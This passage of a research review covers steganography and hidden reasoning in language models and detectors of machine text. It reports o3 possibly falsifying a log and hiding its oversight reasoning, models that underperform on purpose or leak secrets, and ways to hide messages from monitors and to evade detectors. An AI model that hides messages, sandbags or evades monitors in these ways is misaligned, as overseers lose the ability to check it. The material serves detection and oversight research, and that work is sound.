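Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a possible case in o3. In one test, the model recorded measurements that exceeded a limit and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of its capability training and its release, a period that included safety training, the share of responses that discussed grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The two researchers cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons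 or learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of the text. In another test, where the model had a reason to underperform on purpose, discussion of grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents models' limited control over their reasoning text as reassuring. This limitation makes deliberate disguise less likely, but training can select for normal-looking reasoning even if the model doesn't intend to disguise anything.

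Readable reasoning may be a sign of earlier optimization pressure. DeepSeek had people and another model rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, then trained R1 on the result. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the vivid, human tone of R1's reasoning mainly to such engineering. The researcher who described o3's safety training argues that unusually clear reasoning from any developer should raise suspicion of such pressure. Nostalgebraist objects that the theory can't be falsified if it treats illegible text as evidence of natural drift and legible text as evidence of hidden pressure.

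Records of how a developer trained its model would help settle the dispute, but outsiders rarely have them. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that there had been no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. METR had not independently verified this.

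## Experiments on finding hidden messages in model output

When text without a hidden message also comes from a language model, detecting hidden messages (steganalysis) is harder than detecting machine text. The detector has to distinguish a model's ordinary output from output of the same model that carries a message, so a machine-like style doesn't help it tell them apart. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 steganalysis methods. The more recent ones are mostly trained detectors, and researchers usually test them on film reviews, tweets and news. Only five of the methods suit large language models, although most schemes for hiding messages in generated text can already use such models.

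### Payload and the choice of ordinary text

Detection depends heavily on how much hidden information a text contains. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) had two 7-billion-parameter models write answers of about 64 or 256 tokens, then made versions with hidden messages. One encoding hid one bit in every token by steering the choice of token. The other hid one to four bits in the whole text by swapping a few words for synonyms. The detector was a logistic regression, a simple classifier, that used 17 features. Ten were measures such as perplexity and the share of unlikely tokens under two scoring models, five compared the two models, and two concerned meaning. The test topics did not appear in the training data.

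| Texts | AUROC against ordinary answers | Flagged at a strict threshold | Flagged at a lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per token | 0.986 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| One to four bits per text | 0.725 | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |
| Ordinary answers | | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |

At the strict threshold, the detector flagged synonym messages no more often than ordinary answers. As a result, having another model rewrite only the flagged texts destroyed just one of the 104 synonym messages, while rewriting every text destroyed 103. The two encodings differ in how they change the text as well as in payload, since one steers every token and the other swaps a few words. Steering should be easier to detect in a longer text, because the distortion recurs at every token. Synonym swaps should be harder to detect, because a fixed number of changes is spread over more words.

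*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) describes a scheme that hides a secret text in a stegotext no longer than the secret text itself. A language model assigns the stegotext a lower probability than the secret text, so this very high payload leaves a trace in the likelihood.

Classifiers can appear to detect even schemes that have security proofs. In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity* (2024), three classifiers reached an F1 of about 81% on text from the model Qwen2 with messages hidden by Discop, a scheme that leaves the model's distribution unchanged. After an adjustment to the generated text, F1 for Discop was between 53% and 70% across the tests. The paper describes these scores as a measure of how well the text fits a domain, so the classifiers were probably comparing stegotext with writing from that domain rather than with the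 model's ordinary output. If so, they would have flagged much of the ordinary output too. Interpreting a steganalysis accuracy figure requires knowing where the covertext came from.

### Tokens that never appear

A scheme with no divergence in theory can leave a trace if its software rounds probabilities. Schemes based on arithmetic coding divide a range of whole numbers among the candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and the encrypted message selects a number. With 16 bits of precision, the range has 65,536 numbers, so if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, at least 34,464 of them get no number and can never appear. Yan and Murawaki add that the available precision changes at each step, which makes some distortion inevitable in these schemes.

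A warden with the same model could look for the missing tokens. If they have a combined probability of 0.3% at each position, an ordinary text of 1,530 tokens would contain between four and five of them on average, and none only 1% of the time (0.997¹⁵³⁰). A single such token would show that a text is not a stegotext, so flagging every text of this length that contains none would catch every stegotext at a 1% false positive rate.

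Higher precision weakens this test. With 32 bits, a token is excluded only if its probability is below about one in four billion, so the warden might need a very large amount of text. The test also fails if ordinary users of the model sample with a cut-off such as top-k, because the cut-off removes the same rare tokens from the covertext.

Some fixes for ambiguous tokenization also remove tokens. Jiang (2026), in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, gives the example of a sender whose software chooses "week" and then "end", while the recipient's software reads the single token "weekend" and loses the message. Such ambiguity affected at most 11 in 1,000 tokens in English, Chinese and Japanese, but the errors accumulate over a message. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language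 Models* (2025) found that the ambiguity garbled 5% to 10% of 128-bit messages.

One type of fix removes candidates until no remaining token is the beginning of another. A sender who keeps "week" then can't use "weekend" at that point, even though the original model might have chosen it. Jiang's alternative uses the secret key to choose which of the two to keep, with odds that leave each word's overall probability unchanged. It still leaves 91% to 93% of the text's entropy available for the message, so the sender can remove this trace with little loss of capacity.

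### How well language models hide messages

These schemes run as software outside the model. Researchers have also tested whether a language model can hide a message through its own choice of words. In 2025 Artur Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models could not pass short messages without a monitoring model noticing, unless they had help such as an unmonitored scratchpad and an agreed code. Anwar and colleagues cite the same study as finding that models can reason in simple codes when told to, but less well as the reasoning gets longer or more complex.

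Training can produce such encodings without anyone asking for them. Anwar and colleagues describe an experiment by Skaf and colleagues in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve problems while a program penalized certain words and symbols. The model replaced them with synonyms and with look-alike characters, such as a full-width "H" for an ordinary one. Checking the character codes would expose the look-alikes but not the synonyms, which are ordinary words. Mathew and colleagues trained models to communicate secretly under oversight and, according to Dimgba and Williams, found that neither oversight nor paraphrasing consistently prevented it.

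More recent measurements show large differences between models. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the smaller models of three leading developers, to hide messages in answers to everyday requests. Across 7,200 answers and six encoding rules, a program that tried to extract each message independently of the model meant to read it found 168 messages that the reading model had missed. Studies that count only the messages the reading model recovers therefore underestimate how often models hide something.

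The program also found 706 messages in patterns of word length or initial letters that the instructions had not specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, Claude 23 and GPT 8. The same procedures found no matches in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, so the 706 are unlikely to be chance matches. A warden who knew the instructions but looked only for their most obvious implementation would have missed these messages.

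The models' ability to read hidden messages varied even more. Given the same 158 texts and the encoding rule, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. But when Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one four times. It may have been correcting the altered message to a more plausible word. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

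Tailor and colleagues did not test whether a monitor would have noticed the messages, and larger models may be better at hiding them. Models that can write and run code can also use it to hide messages. Dimgba and Williams cite a 2026 study by Rippin and colleagues in which such agents built sophisticated steganographic systems.

### Models trained to leak a secret

An attacker could train a model to take confidential details from its prompts and hide them in its public answers. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained models to do this in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* to study how to detect it. Each prompt contained a four-letter secret, which the model hid in 32 tokens of its answer, at one bit per token. On new secrets, the best 8-billion-parameter model got all 32 bits right 78% of the time. The best 70-billion-parameter model, which had less training, did so 19% of the time.

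Westphal and colleagues argue that perplexity and KL divergence are of little use here, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's distribution. They calculate that a model could hide 10 bits per token while its next-token probabilities diverge from the original model's by as little as 0.026 nats. The calculation assumes that the token the message requires is the model's second choice, with a probability of 30%. But at 10 bits per token, the message determines which of 1,024 groups each token must come from, and even the most likely token in the required group will usually have a probability much lower than 30%.

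The resulting text would also be conspicuous. If each token carries 10 random bits, the average surprise per token is at least 10 bits under any model that doesn't know the code, so the perplexity is at least 1,024. Westphal and colleagues' argument is sounder for the one bit per token they used, because the minimum perplexity is then only 2, which is well within the range of ordinary text.

They instead looked for a trace in the models' activations, using simple classifiers called linear probes. In most of the fine-tuned models, probes on the final layer predicted the hidden bits with 95% to 100% accuracy, compared with about 60% in the original models. These probes require knowledge of the encoding. A second type is designed to reconstruct the secret itself without that knowledge, and its reconstructions were closer to the true secret in the fine-tuned models than in the originals.

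In a further test, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. The second type of probe still found a difference in every case except one fully fine-tuned model, while the bit probes found one in only three of eight cases.

The method requires access to the model's activations, an original version for comparison, and some idea of which part of the prompt is secret. A model might also be trained to avoid it. Dimgba and Williams mention later work by Westphal and colleagues, who found that an adapted attack evaded such probes but that certain conditions restored detection.

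The training also lowered average scores on four standard tests of knowledge and common sense by 9 to 33 percentage points. Mixing in 25% ordinary training examples reduced the drop to between 3 and 25 points without weakening the leak, so an attacker can make this warning sign harder to notice.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Text can pass a trait from one model to another even if nobody has encoded a message in it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they call subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed everything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

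Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned through training on insecure code. A student trained on its number sequences gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The filter in this test also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Language models asked to classify the data did not reliably detect the trait.

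The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The signal is therefore probably a pattern in the numbers that affects only a model with those weights, rather than the content of the numbers.

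The result is consistent with the theory of detection. The numbers must differ statistically from those of an ordinary teacher, or the two groups of students would have turned out the same. Training a student in effect measures that difference, but only if the investigator uses the right original model and asks the student the right questions.

### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues base a general test on this dependence on the reader. Because a model's reasoning has no known covertext distribution, they give the same text to a Receiver, which may be able to decode it, and to a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the code. To test whether a model is leaving itself messages in its reasoning, they use that same model as the Receiver.

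The auditor chooses a task with known answers and measures how much the text raises each reader's accuracy. The steganographic gap is

gap = Receiver's gain − Sentinel's gain,

and the normalized gap divides this by the Receiver's gain. Suppose both readers solve 50% of the problems without the text. With it, the Receiver solves 90% and the Sentinel 60%. The gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalized gap is 30/40, or 0.75. Three-quarters of the benefit was unavailable to the Sentinel.

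In their experiments, Anwar and colleagues used codes they had planted. In the simplest experiment, both readers were the same model, but the Sentinel saw the reasoning with some words in a letter-substitution cipher. The normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all were.

They also trained small models to track a series of coin flips using codewords. When the Receiver was a model that used two codewords for heads and two for tails, the normalized gap was 0.92 for a Sentinel that had learned none of them and 0.29 for one that had learned half (gains of 52 points for the Receiver and 37 for the Sentinel). When the Receiver was the model with half the codewords and the Sentinel had none, the gap was 0.70. The Sentinel lacked two of the Receiver's codewords in both the 0.29 and 0.70 cases, so counting unknown words would not have predicted how much information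 it was missing.

In a more realistic test, they trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it inserted a hidden trigger into a program. The readers had to identify the trigger from the reasoning. The gap grew as the number of training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000.

The test should not raise an alarm when any reader can understand the signal. In an experiment to check this, a model learned to summarize loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. Both readers could use the tone to predict the loan decision and were right 88% of the time, so the gap was not positive.

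### The choice of the second reader

A positive gap proves only that the Sentinel missed something useful, which may be due to a code or to the Sentinel's lack of ability. In the experiments by Tailor and colleagues, Gemini and Claude both had the encoding rule for 158 texts, yet a test on those texts with Gemini as the Receiver and Claude as the Sentinel would show a very large gap. In another set of 72 texts, instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's successes from five to 57, so much of the apparent gap would reflect how the auditor had prompted the Sentinel.

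With a weak Sentinel, the gap can also fail to reveal a code, because the Sentinel may gain more from the text than the Receiver does simply by doing worse without it. If the text raises the Receiver from 70% to 90% and the Sentinel from 30% to 80%, the gap is −30 points, even though the Sentinel is still 10 points less accurate. Anwar and colleagues observed negative gaps of this kind with a smaller Sentinel. In the loan experiment, the Sentinel and Receiver ended at the same accuracy, but the Sentinel gained twice as much, giving a normalized gap of −1.00.

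An unfamiliar style can mislead the Sentinel too. In a second set of loan experiments, one code used capital or lower-case headings to indicate nationality. The Sentinel's accuracy was 48% on these summaries and 68% on ordinary ones, because the coded summaries' long, cautious prose differed from the summaries it had learned from. When Anwar and colleagues first had the Sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35. Models often write in unusual ways after outcome-only training, so this kind of error seems likely in real reasoning.

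Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels of different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code. In the coin-flip task, giving the Sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap because it worked out the codewords more often. For human oversight, people could serve as the Sentinel, so the test would measure whether the text contains useful information they can't read.

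The choice of task also matters. The substitution cipher left digits unchanged, so it barely affected a Sentinel that had to solve mathematics problems from the reasoning. The gap was large when the same Sentinel had to find remarks about being tested. An auditor who checked only the answers to the mathematics problems would have found nothing. The test also misses information that the Receiver will use only later, and a model that suspects an audit could deliberately do badly to reduce its own gain.

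### Paraphrasing the reasoning and training on it again

In 2025, Fabien Roger of Anthropic proposed a test for codes hidden in a model's reasoning. It starts with correct reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Another model paraphrases this reasoning, which is meant to keep the steps but remove any code in the wording. Roger then trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the model needed a code to solve the problems, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. The test doesn't require a second reader who is ignorant of the code.

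For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two copies performed about equally well. Roger took this as evidence that the model's reasoning did not depend on information hidden in its wording. Anthropic later used the same kind of test when evaluating Claude Opus 4.6.

Anwar and colleagues examined the paraphrasing step by planting six codes for nationality in summaries of loan applications. A trained decoder was 100% accurate on the original summaries, compared with about 50% for guessing. They then measured its accuracy after a light paraphrase, which used a prompt adapted from Roger's, and after an aggressive paraphrase, which used a prompt telling the paraphraser to disrupt hidden messages.

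| What carried the code | Accuracy after light paraphrase | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrase | Steganographic gap in the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Neutral summary or invented risks | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
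| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The light paraphrase removed only one of the six codes. The aggressive one weakened all four codes that relied on form or wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the sampled summaries. In one summary, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses. Neither paraphrase removed the two codes that depended on meaning, and a faithful paraphrase can't be expected to.

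Equal performance by the two copies can therefore mean that there was no code, that the code survived paraphrasing, or that the base model failed to learn the code from the original reasoning. Worse performance after paraphrasing is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have removed legitimate steps. Roger acknowledged that both the paraphrasing and the retraining complicate interpretation.

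The six codes show that Roger's test can fail, but not how often it would fail on codes that arise in training. Anwar and colleagues planted the codes using clear examples. They measured only whether a decoder could still read each code, and did not retrain a base model on the paraphrases. There are also fewer ways to hide a code in the meaning of mathematical reasoning than in that of a loan summary, although a model could still encode a message in its choice of which method to try first.

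The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, but the test conditions were favourable. Anwar and colleagues already knew that the hidden information concerned the loan decision, and they used that decision as the auditing task. An auditor of real reasoning would have to guess a code's purpose.

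## Experiments on removing the traces by paraphrasing

Most detectors of machine text measure wording, which paraphrasing changes. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test of how paraphrasing affects detection. It introduces DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser trained on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels. Users can set how many words DIPPER replaces and how much it reorders the content.

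In one test, GPT-2 XL continued Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens and DIPPER rewrote the results once. At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, detected 70.3% of the original texts and 4.6% of the most heavily rewritten ones. The detection rate fell from 13.9% to 1.2% for GPTZero and from 100% to 57.2% for a watermark detector. But RankGen, a model that scores how well a passage continues a prompt, flagged 13.5% of the originals and 28.5% of the paraphrases, probably because the paraphrases fitted their prompts less well. This result, from 2023, already suggested that paraphrasing could add a trace as well as remove one.

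Krishna and colleagues proposed retrieval as a defence against paraphrasing. The company that runs a model stores every output, and anyone with a suspicious text can check whether a stored output has similar content. With 15 million stored texts, this method detected 97.3% of paraphrases of book-like passages and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like ones, while flagging 1% of human texts. Sadasivan and colleagues' argument that detection must fail as models improve doesn't apply to retrieval, because it doesn't rely on statistical differences between human and machine writing.

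Retrieval has other limits. When the store of past outputs grew from one million to 15 million texts, the detection rate for Wikipedia-like passages fell by almost ten percentage points, and a popular service could produce 15 million outputs within days. Retrieval also found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases only 20 tokens long. It raises privacy concerns, and it can't cover models that people run on their own computers. A match may not show who wrote a text. If a student asks an assistant to correct an essay, the store will contain a close match for the student's own draft.

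### The same paraphraser against newer detectors

Shill and Nandi repeated the DIPPER test in 2026 with nine detectors, not including DetectGPT. They used 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, a public collection. They also put the human texts through the same paraphraser, a step that earlier tests had usually left out. The second column of figures below compares paraphrased machine texts with unaltered human texts, and the third compares paraphrased machine texts with paraphrased human texts.

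| Detector | AUROC, nothing paraphrased | AUROC, machine text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased | Detection at 1% false positives, before | Detection, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 0.81 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 0.828 | 0.913 | 0.73 | 69% | 59% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 XL | 0.763 | 0.907 | 0.74 | 58% | 53% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.849 | 0.66 | 38% | 26% |
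| Lastde | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 41% | 18% |
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.752 | 0.693 | 0.67 | 21% | 6% |
| Mean log-rank | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.68 | 23% | 7% |
| RADAR (trained) | 0.874 | 0.857 | 0.79 | 24% | 21% |
| RoBERTa classifier (trained) | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.65 | 23% | 19% |

Paraphrasing the machine text raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at the strict threshold. This is possible because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the detection rate depends only on the top of it. Suppose a detector ranks 70% of machine texts above every human text and the other 30% above only half of the human texts. Its AUROC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and it catches 70% of machine texts. Paraphrasing might pull the scores together so that 60% of machine texts still rank above every human text and the other 40% rank above 90% of the human texts. The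 AUROC would then rise to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, while detection would fall to 60%.

The real scores followed roughly this pattern. The machine texts came from 11 models with two sampling methods each, and Binoculars' AUROC ranged from 1.000 on some ChatGPT output to 0.430 on text sampled from MPT. Paraphrasing made the scores more uniform, which Shill and Nandi attribute to DIPPER leaving its own signature.

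DIPPER therefore weakens Binoculars much less than it weakened DetectGPT. The fall in Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 68% is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 13 percentage points. The older statistics, mean log-likelihood and mean log-rank, still lost about 70% of their detections. DIPPER lowered every detector's detection rate on RAID, but on a second collection, DetectRL, it raised the rate of five detectors, lowered that of three and left one unchanged.

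Shill and Nandi write in a heading that paraphrasing "no longer evades most detectors", which is true of DIPPER but not of rewriting in general. DetectRL also contains texts that were machine-translated into another language and back. This back-translation reduced Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 9%, and every other zero-shot detector in the study caught 7% of the texts or less. RADAR, a trained detector, caught 43%, up from 41%.

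### Altering the human texts as well

The gains in AUROC disappear when the human texts go through the same rewriting. Across both collections, Shill and Nandi tested 162 combinations of a detector and an alteration, including misspellings, extra spaces and invisible characters. When they altered only the machine text, as is usual, AUROC rose for 39 combinations, 31 of them significantly. When they altered both kinds of text, AUROC did not rise significantly for any combination and fell significantly for 93.

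This result is to be expected mathematically, because any rule that sorts rewritten texts can also sort the originals if an investigator rewrites them first. Rewriting both kinds of text in the same way therefore can't make them easier for the best possible detector to separate. It could still help a poor detector, but it did not in these tests.

Paraphrasing or polishing with a language model can also lead to false accusations against human writers. At thresholds that flagged about 1% of unaltered human texts, Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts that DIPPER had paraphrased, and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20%. On DetectRL, Binoculars flagged 14% of human texts that a language model had polished. Such a flag may correctly indicate that a model produced the final wording, even though a person wrote the original text.

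Inserting invisible characters into only the machine texts raised the AUROC of mean log-likelihood from 0.752 to 0.996, but the same detector flagged 98% of human texts that contained them. When both kinds of text contained the characters, its AUROC was 0.576. Unlike paraphrasing, this change is easy to reverse. Deleting the invisible characters and normalizing the rest restored 97% of the texts exactly and returned every detector to its original performance.

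The same reasoning explains why a proposed defence failed. If paraphrased text looks more machine-like, an investigator might paraphrase every suspicious document and score the paraphrases, because an evader can't control what the paraphraser will write. Shill and Nandi tried this with five paraphrases each of 100 human texts and 100 machine texts. The mean Fast-DetectGPT score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human texts, so the gap shrank from 4.80 to 1.18. The AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 for the original machine texts and from 0.96 to 0.77 for already paraphrased ones.

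The human texts in this test moved away from the machine end of the scale, whereas DIPPER had moved them towards it in the main test. Paraphrasing evidently doesn't always shift texts in the same direction, so an investigator who doesn't know how someone rewrote a text can't simply correct for the shift.

### Synonyms

Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms weakened the zero-shot detectors on RAID more than DIPPER did. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74% to 30% and its AUROC from 0.854 to 0.67. The altered texts also stayed closer in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for DIPPER's paraphrases.

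A synonym is usually a less likely word than the model's own choice. Human texts already contain more unlikely words, so replacing words with synonyms changes their scores less. Binoculars' scores for machine texts moved towards the human end by 74% of the original gap between the two kinds of text, while its scores for human texts moved in the same direction by 30% of that gap.

The AUROC of the two trained detectors fell by less than 0.03, which suggests that they rely on features other than the probability of each word. This doesn't make them the better choice, because RADAR's detection rate at the strict threshold still fell from 24% to 16%, about half of Binoculars' rate on the same altered texts.

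When the human texts also had words swapped for synonyms, Binoculars' AUROC was 0.80, close to the original 0.854. Most of the difference between human and machine writing remained, but the machine texts' scores had moved into the range of unaltered human texts. An investigator who knew about the swaps and had human texts with similar swaps could set a new threshold and recover much of the lost performance.

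### Optimizing against a detector

DIPPER is trained without a detector. A detector's score can also serve as the training objective, which makes evading detection a form of optimization pressure. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, generated pairs of continuations with Llama-2-7B, used a detector to label which of the two looked more human, and used the labels for preference training.

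The training took less than a day and did little damage to the model, whose perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0. The AUROC of a RoBERTa-based OpenAI detector fell from 0.84 to 0.63. The AUROC of Originality, a commercial detector that was not used in the training, fell from 0.99 to 0.69. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Winston, were already close to chance before the training, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.53, presumably because Llama-2-7B is a base model.

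When a model was trained against GPTZero with the weakest KL penalty, perplexity on web text reached 29.8 and the output became nonsense, an example of the over-optimization also seen with reward models. Learning to evade one detector also didn't always help against others. Training against a log-probability detector reduced that detector's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.32, but the median AUROC across six open detectors fell only from 0.80 to 0.74. Training against log rank, an equally simple score, brought the median down to 0.60.

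The reweighting formula for preference training suggests why a model trained to evade one detector can still be caught by another. If the reward is a detector's score, two answers with the same score keep the same relative probabilities they had before training. Any feature of the text that is statistically independent of the score therefore keeps its distribution, and a detector that measures such a feature should work as well as it did before.

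Writing style seems to be a feature of this kind. In *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained Mistral-7B to write Reddit comments that Fast-DetectGPT would score as human. They tested its comments with StyleDetect, which converts a text into a list of numbers designed to capture an author's style and measures how close they are to those of a machine-written example. One example from the original model was enough to detect the trained model's comments. The table gives the AUROCs.

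| Model | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Trained against StyleDetect | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.18 means that Fast-DetectGPT rates a random comment by the trained model as more human than a random human comment 82% of the time. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.82, better than the 0.72 before training. This fits the theory that the objective is the best place to look for the trace of optimization, since the objective here was the detector's own score. However, an investigator would have to suspect such training before reversing the score, and a developer could leave the AUROC near 0.5 by stopping training earlier.

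A reader might also notice the change. The trained model ended one comment about a television series with "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative," a style few people use on Reddit.

Training a model against StyleDetect had almost no effect on StyleDetect's performance. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to the variety of human styles, which gives the model conflicting targets. For example, one person writes only in capitals and another only in lower case. The training method may also be partly responsible. If the candidates were all the model's own comments, as in the runs against Fast-DetectGPT, and none resembled a particular person's style, there was no useful candidate to reward.

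### Imitating particular writers

To test whether style is a robust signal, Rivera Soto and colleagues built a paraphraser that imitates a person's style from writing samples, and trained it to avoid detection. On a single text, every detector they tried, including StyleDetect, did little better than guessing. In a few cases, the paraphraser introduced misspellings, all-capital text or content that was not in the original.

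The single texts in these tests were short, averaging 58 to 104 tokens depending on the source. Short texts are hard to classify even if nobody has rewritten them. In Shill and Nandi's tests, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32% when they cut the documents to 50 words.

The texts became distinguishable again when Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged scores over several of them, as the theory of repeated samples predicts. A later version of their paper includes newer source models and reports an AUROC restricted to false positive rates of 1% or less. For rewritten blog posts, the strongest detector scored 0.59 with one text, 0.87 with five, 0.98 with ten and 1.00 with 25. With ten texts, the scores were only 0.68 for Reddit comments and 0.62 for Amazon reviews. In one test on essays, the score was 0.74 with five paragraphs.

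Given these results, a judgement about an account or a publication is easier to defend than one about a single post. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) also reports poor detection of single texts, with optimized rewriting reducing the average detection rate of four detectors to 2.4% at a 1% false positive rate.

The 2025 version of Rivera Soto and colleagues' paper also tried to measure how much the two distributions still overlap. Their measure, AURA, starts from the result of Chakraborty and colleagues on sample size. If a detector reaches an AUROC of ε with n texts, they take the overlap (1 minus the total variation) to be at most

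1 − √(log(2/(1 − ε)) / n).

AURA is the area under the curve of this limit as n grows. With the style detector, AURA was 0.78 for the paper's own paraphraser and 0.00 for every other method tested, including ordinary paraphrasing.

The ranking is informative, but the upper limit on overlap is unreliable. Suppose a source writes exactly like people 90% of the time and otherwise produces texts that no person would write. Its true overlap with human writing is 0.90. In a sample of 50 texts, at least one that no person would write is almost certain to appear, so the AUROC is about 0.997 and the formula puts the overlap at no more than about 0.64. The formula also fails when a detector makes no errors in a finite test, because the logarithm becomes infinite. The later version of the paper leaves AURA out.

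### Model fingerprints after rewriting

Rewriting a text might hide that a model wrote it but still leave evidence of which model did. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell apart answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced accuracy, which means that much of what distinguishes the models is which words they use and how often.

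After another language model had rephrased or translated the answers, accuracy in identifying which of the five assistants wrote them was still above 90%. It stayed well above chance even for summaries. If the same model rewrote all five assistants' answers, its own habits can't explain this result, because they would appear in every rewrite. The remaining differences must come from the content, such as how much detail an assistant gives. ChatGPT tended towards long explanations and Claude towards short, direct ones.

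Base models, which have had no preference training, also have such fingerprints. Sun and colleagues could tell four base models apart with 87.3% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for the instruction-tuned versions, although the two groups answered different kinds of prompts. Differences in sampling settings were much harder to detect. The classifier was right at most 59.6% of the time when distinguishing two sets of answers from one tuned model with different settings, where guessing gives 50%.

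The evidence for separating machine from human text is weaker. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, used simple classifiers based on short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech, or on numerical representations of the text from the language model BERT. The classifiers' F1 scores were about 0.99 on the original texts and between 0.76 and 0.85 after the texts were paraphrased with DIPPER. Labelling every text as machine-written would score 0.67 in a balanced test, so a score near 0.76 suggests that little of the fingerprint remains.

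Even the signal that remains after paraphrasing may not come from the original model. In the same test, paraphrasing with DIPPER raised GPTZero's F1 from 0.41 to 0.64 and another trained detector's from 0.55 to 0.66. A fingerprint that merely survived paraphrasing could not have raised these scores, so it is more likely that DIPPER added something the detectors detected. This may also have helped McGovern and colleagues' classifiers. Comparing paraphrased machine texts with paraphrased human texts would distinguish the original model's traces from those added by DIPPER.

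### What counts as removal

If a detector stops working after a text has been rewritten, several different things could have happened to the trace. To tell them apart, it helps to compare rewritten machine text with untouched human text, and also to compare machine and human texts that have both been rewritten in the same way.

| What happened to the original trace | AUROC against untouched human text | AUROC against rewritten human text | Effect of averaging over more texts |
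|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Replaced by the paraphraser's trace | Far from 0.5 | 0.5 | Only the first comparison becomes clearer |
| Diluted | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Both become clearer |
| Still present, but scores have shifted | 0.5 or lower | Well above 0.5 | The second becomes clearer |

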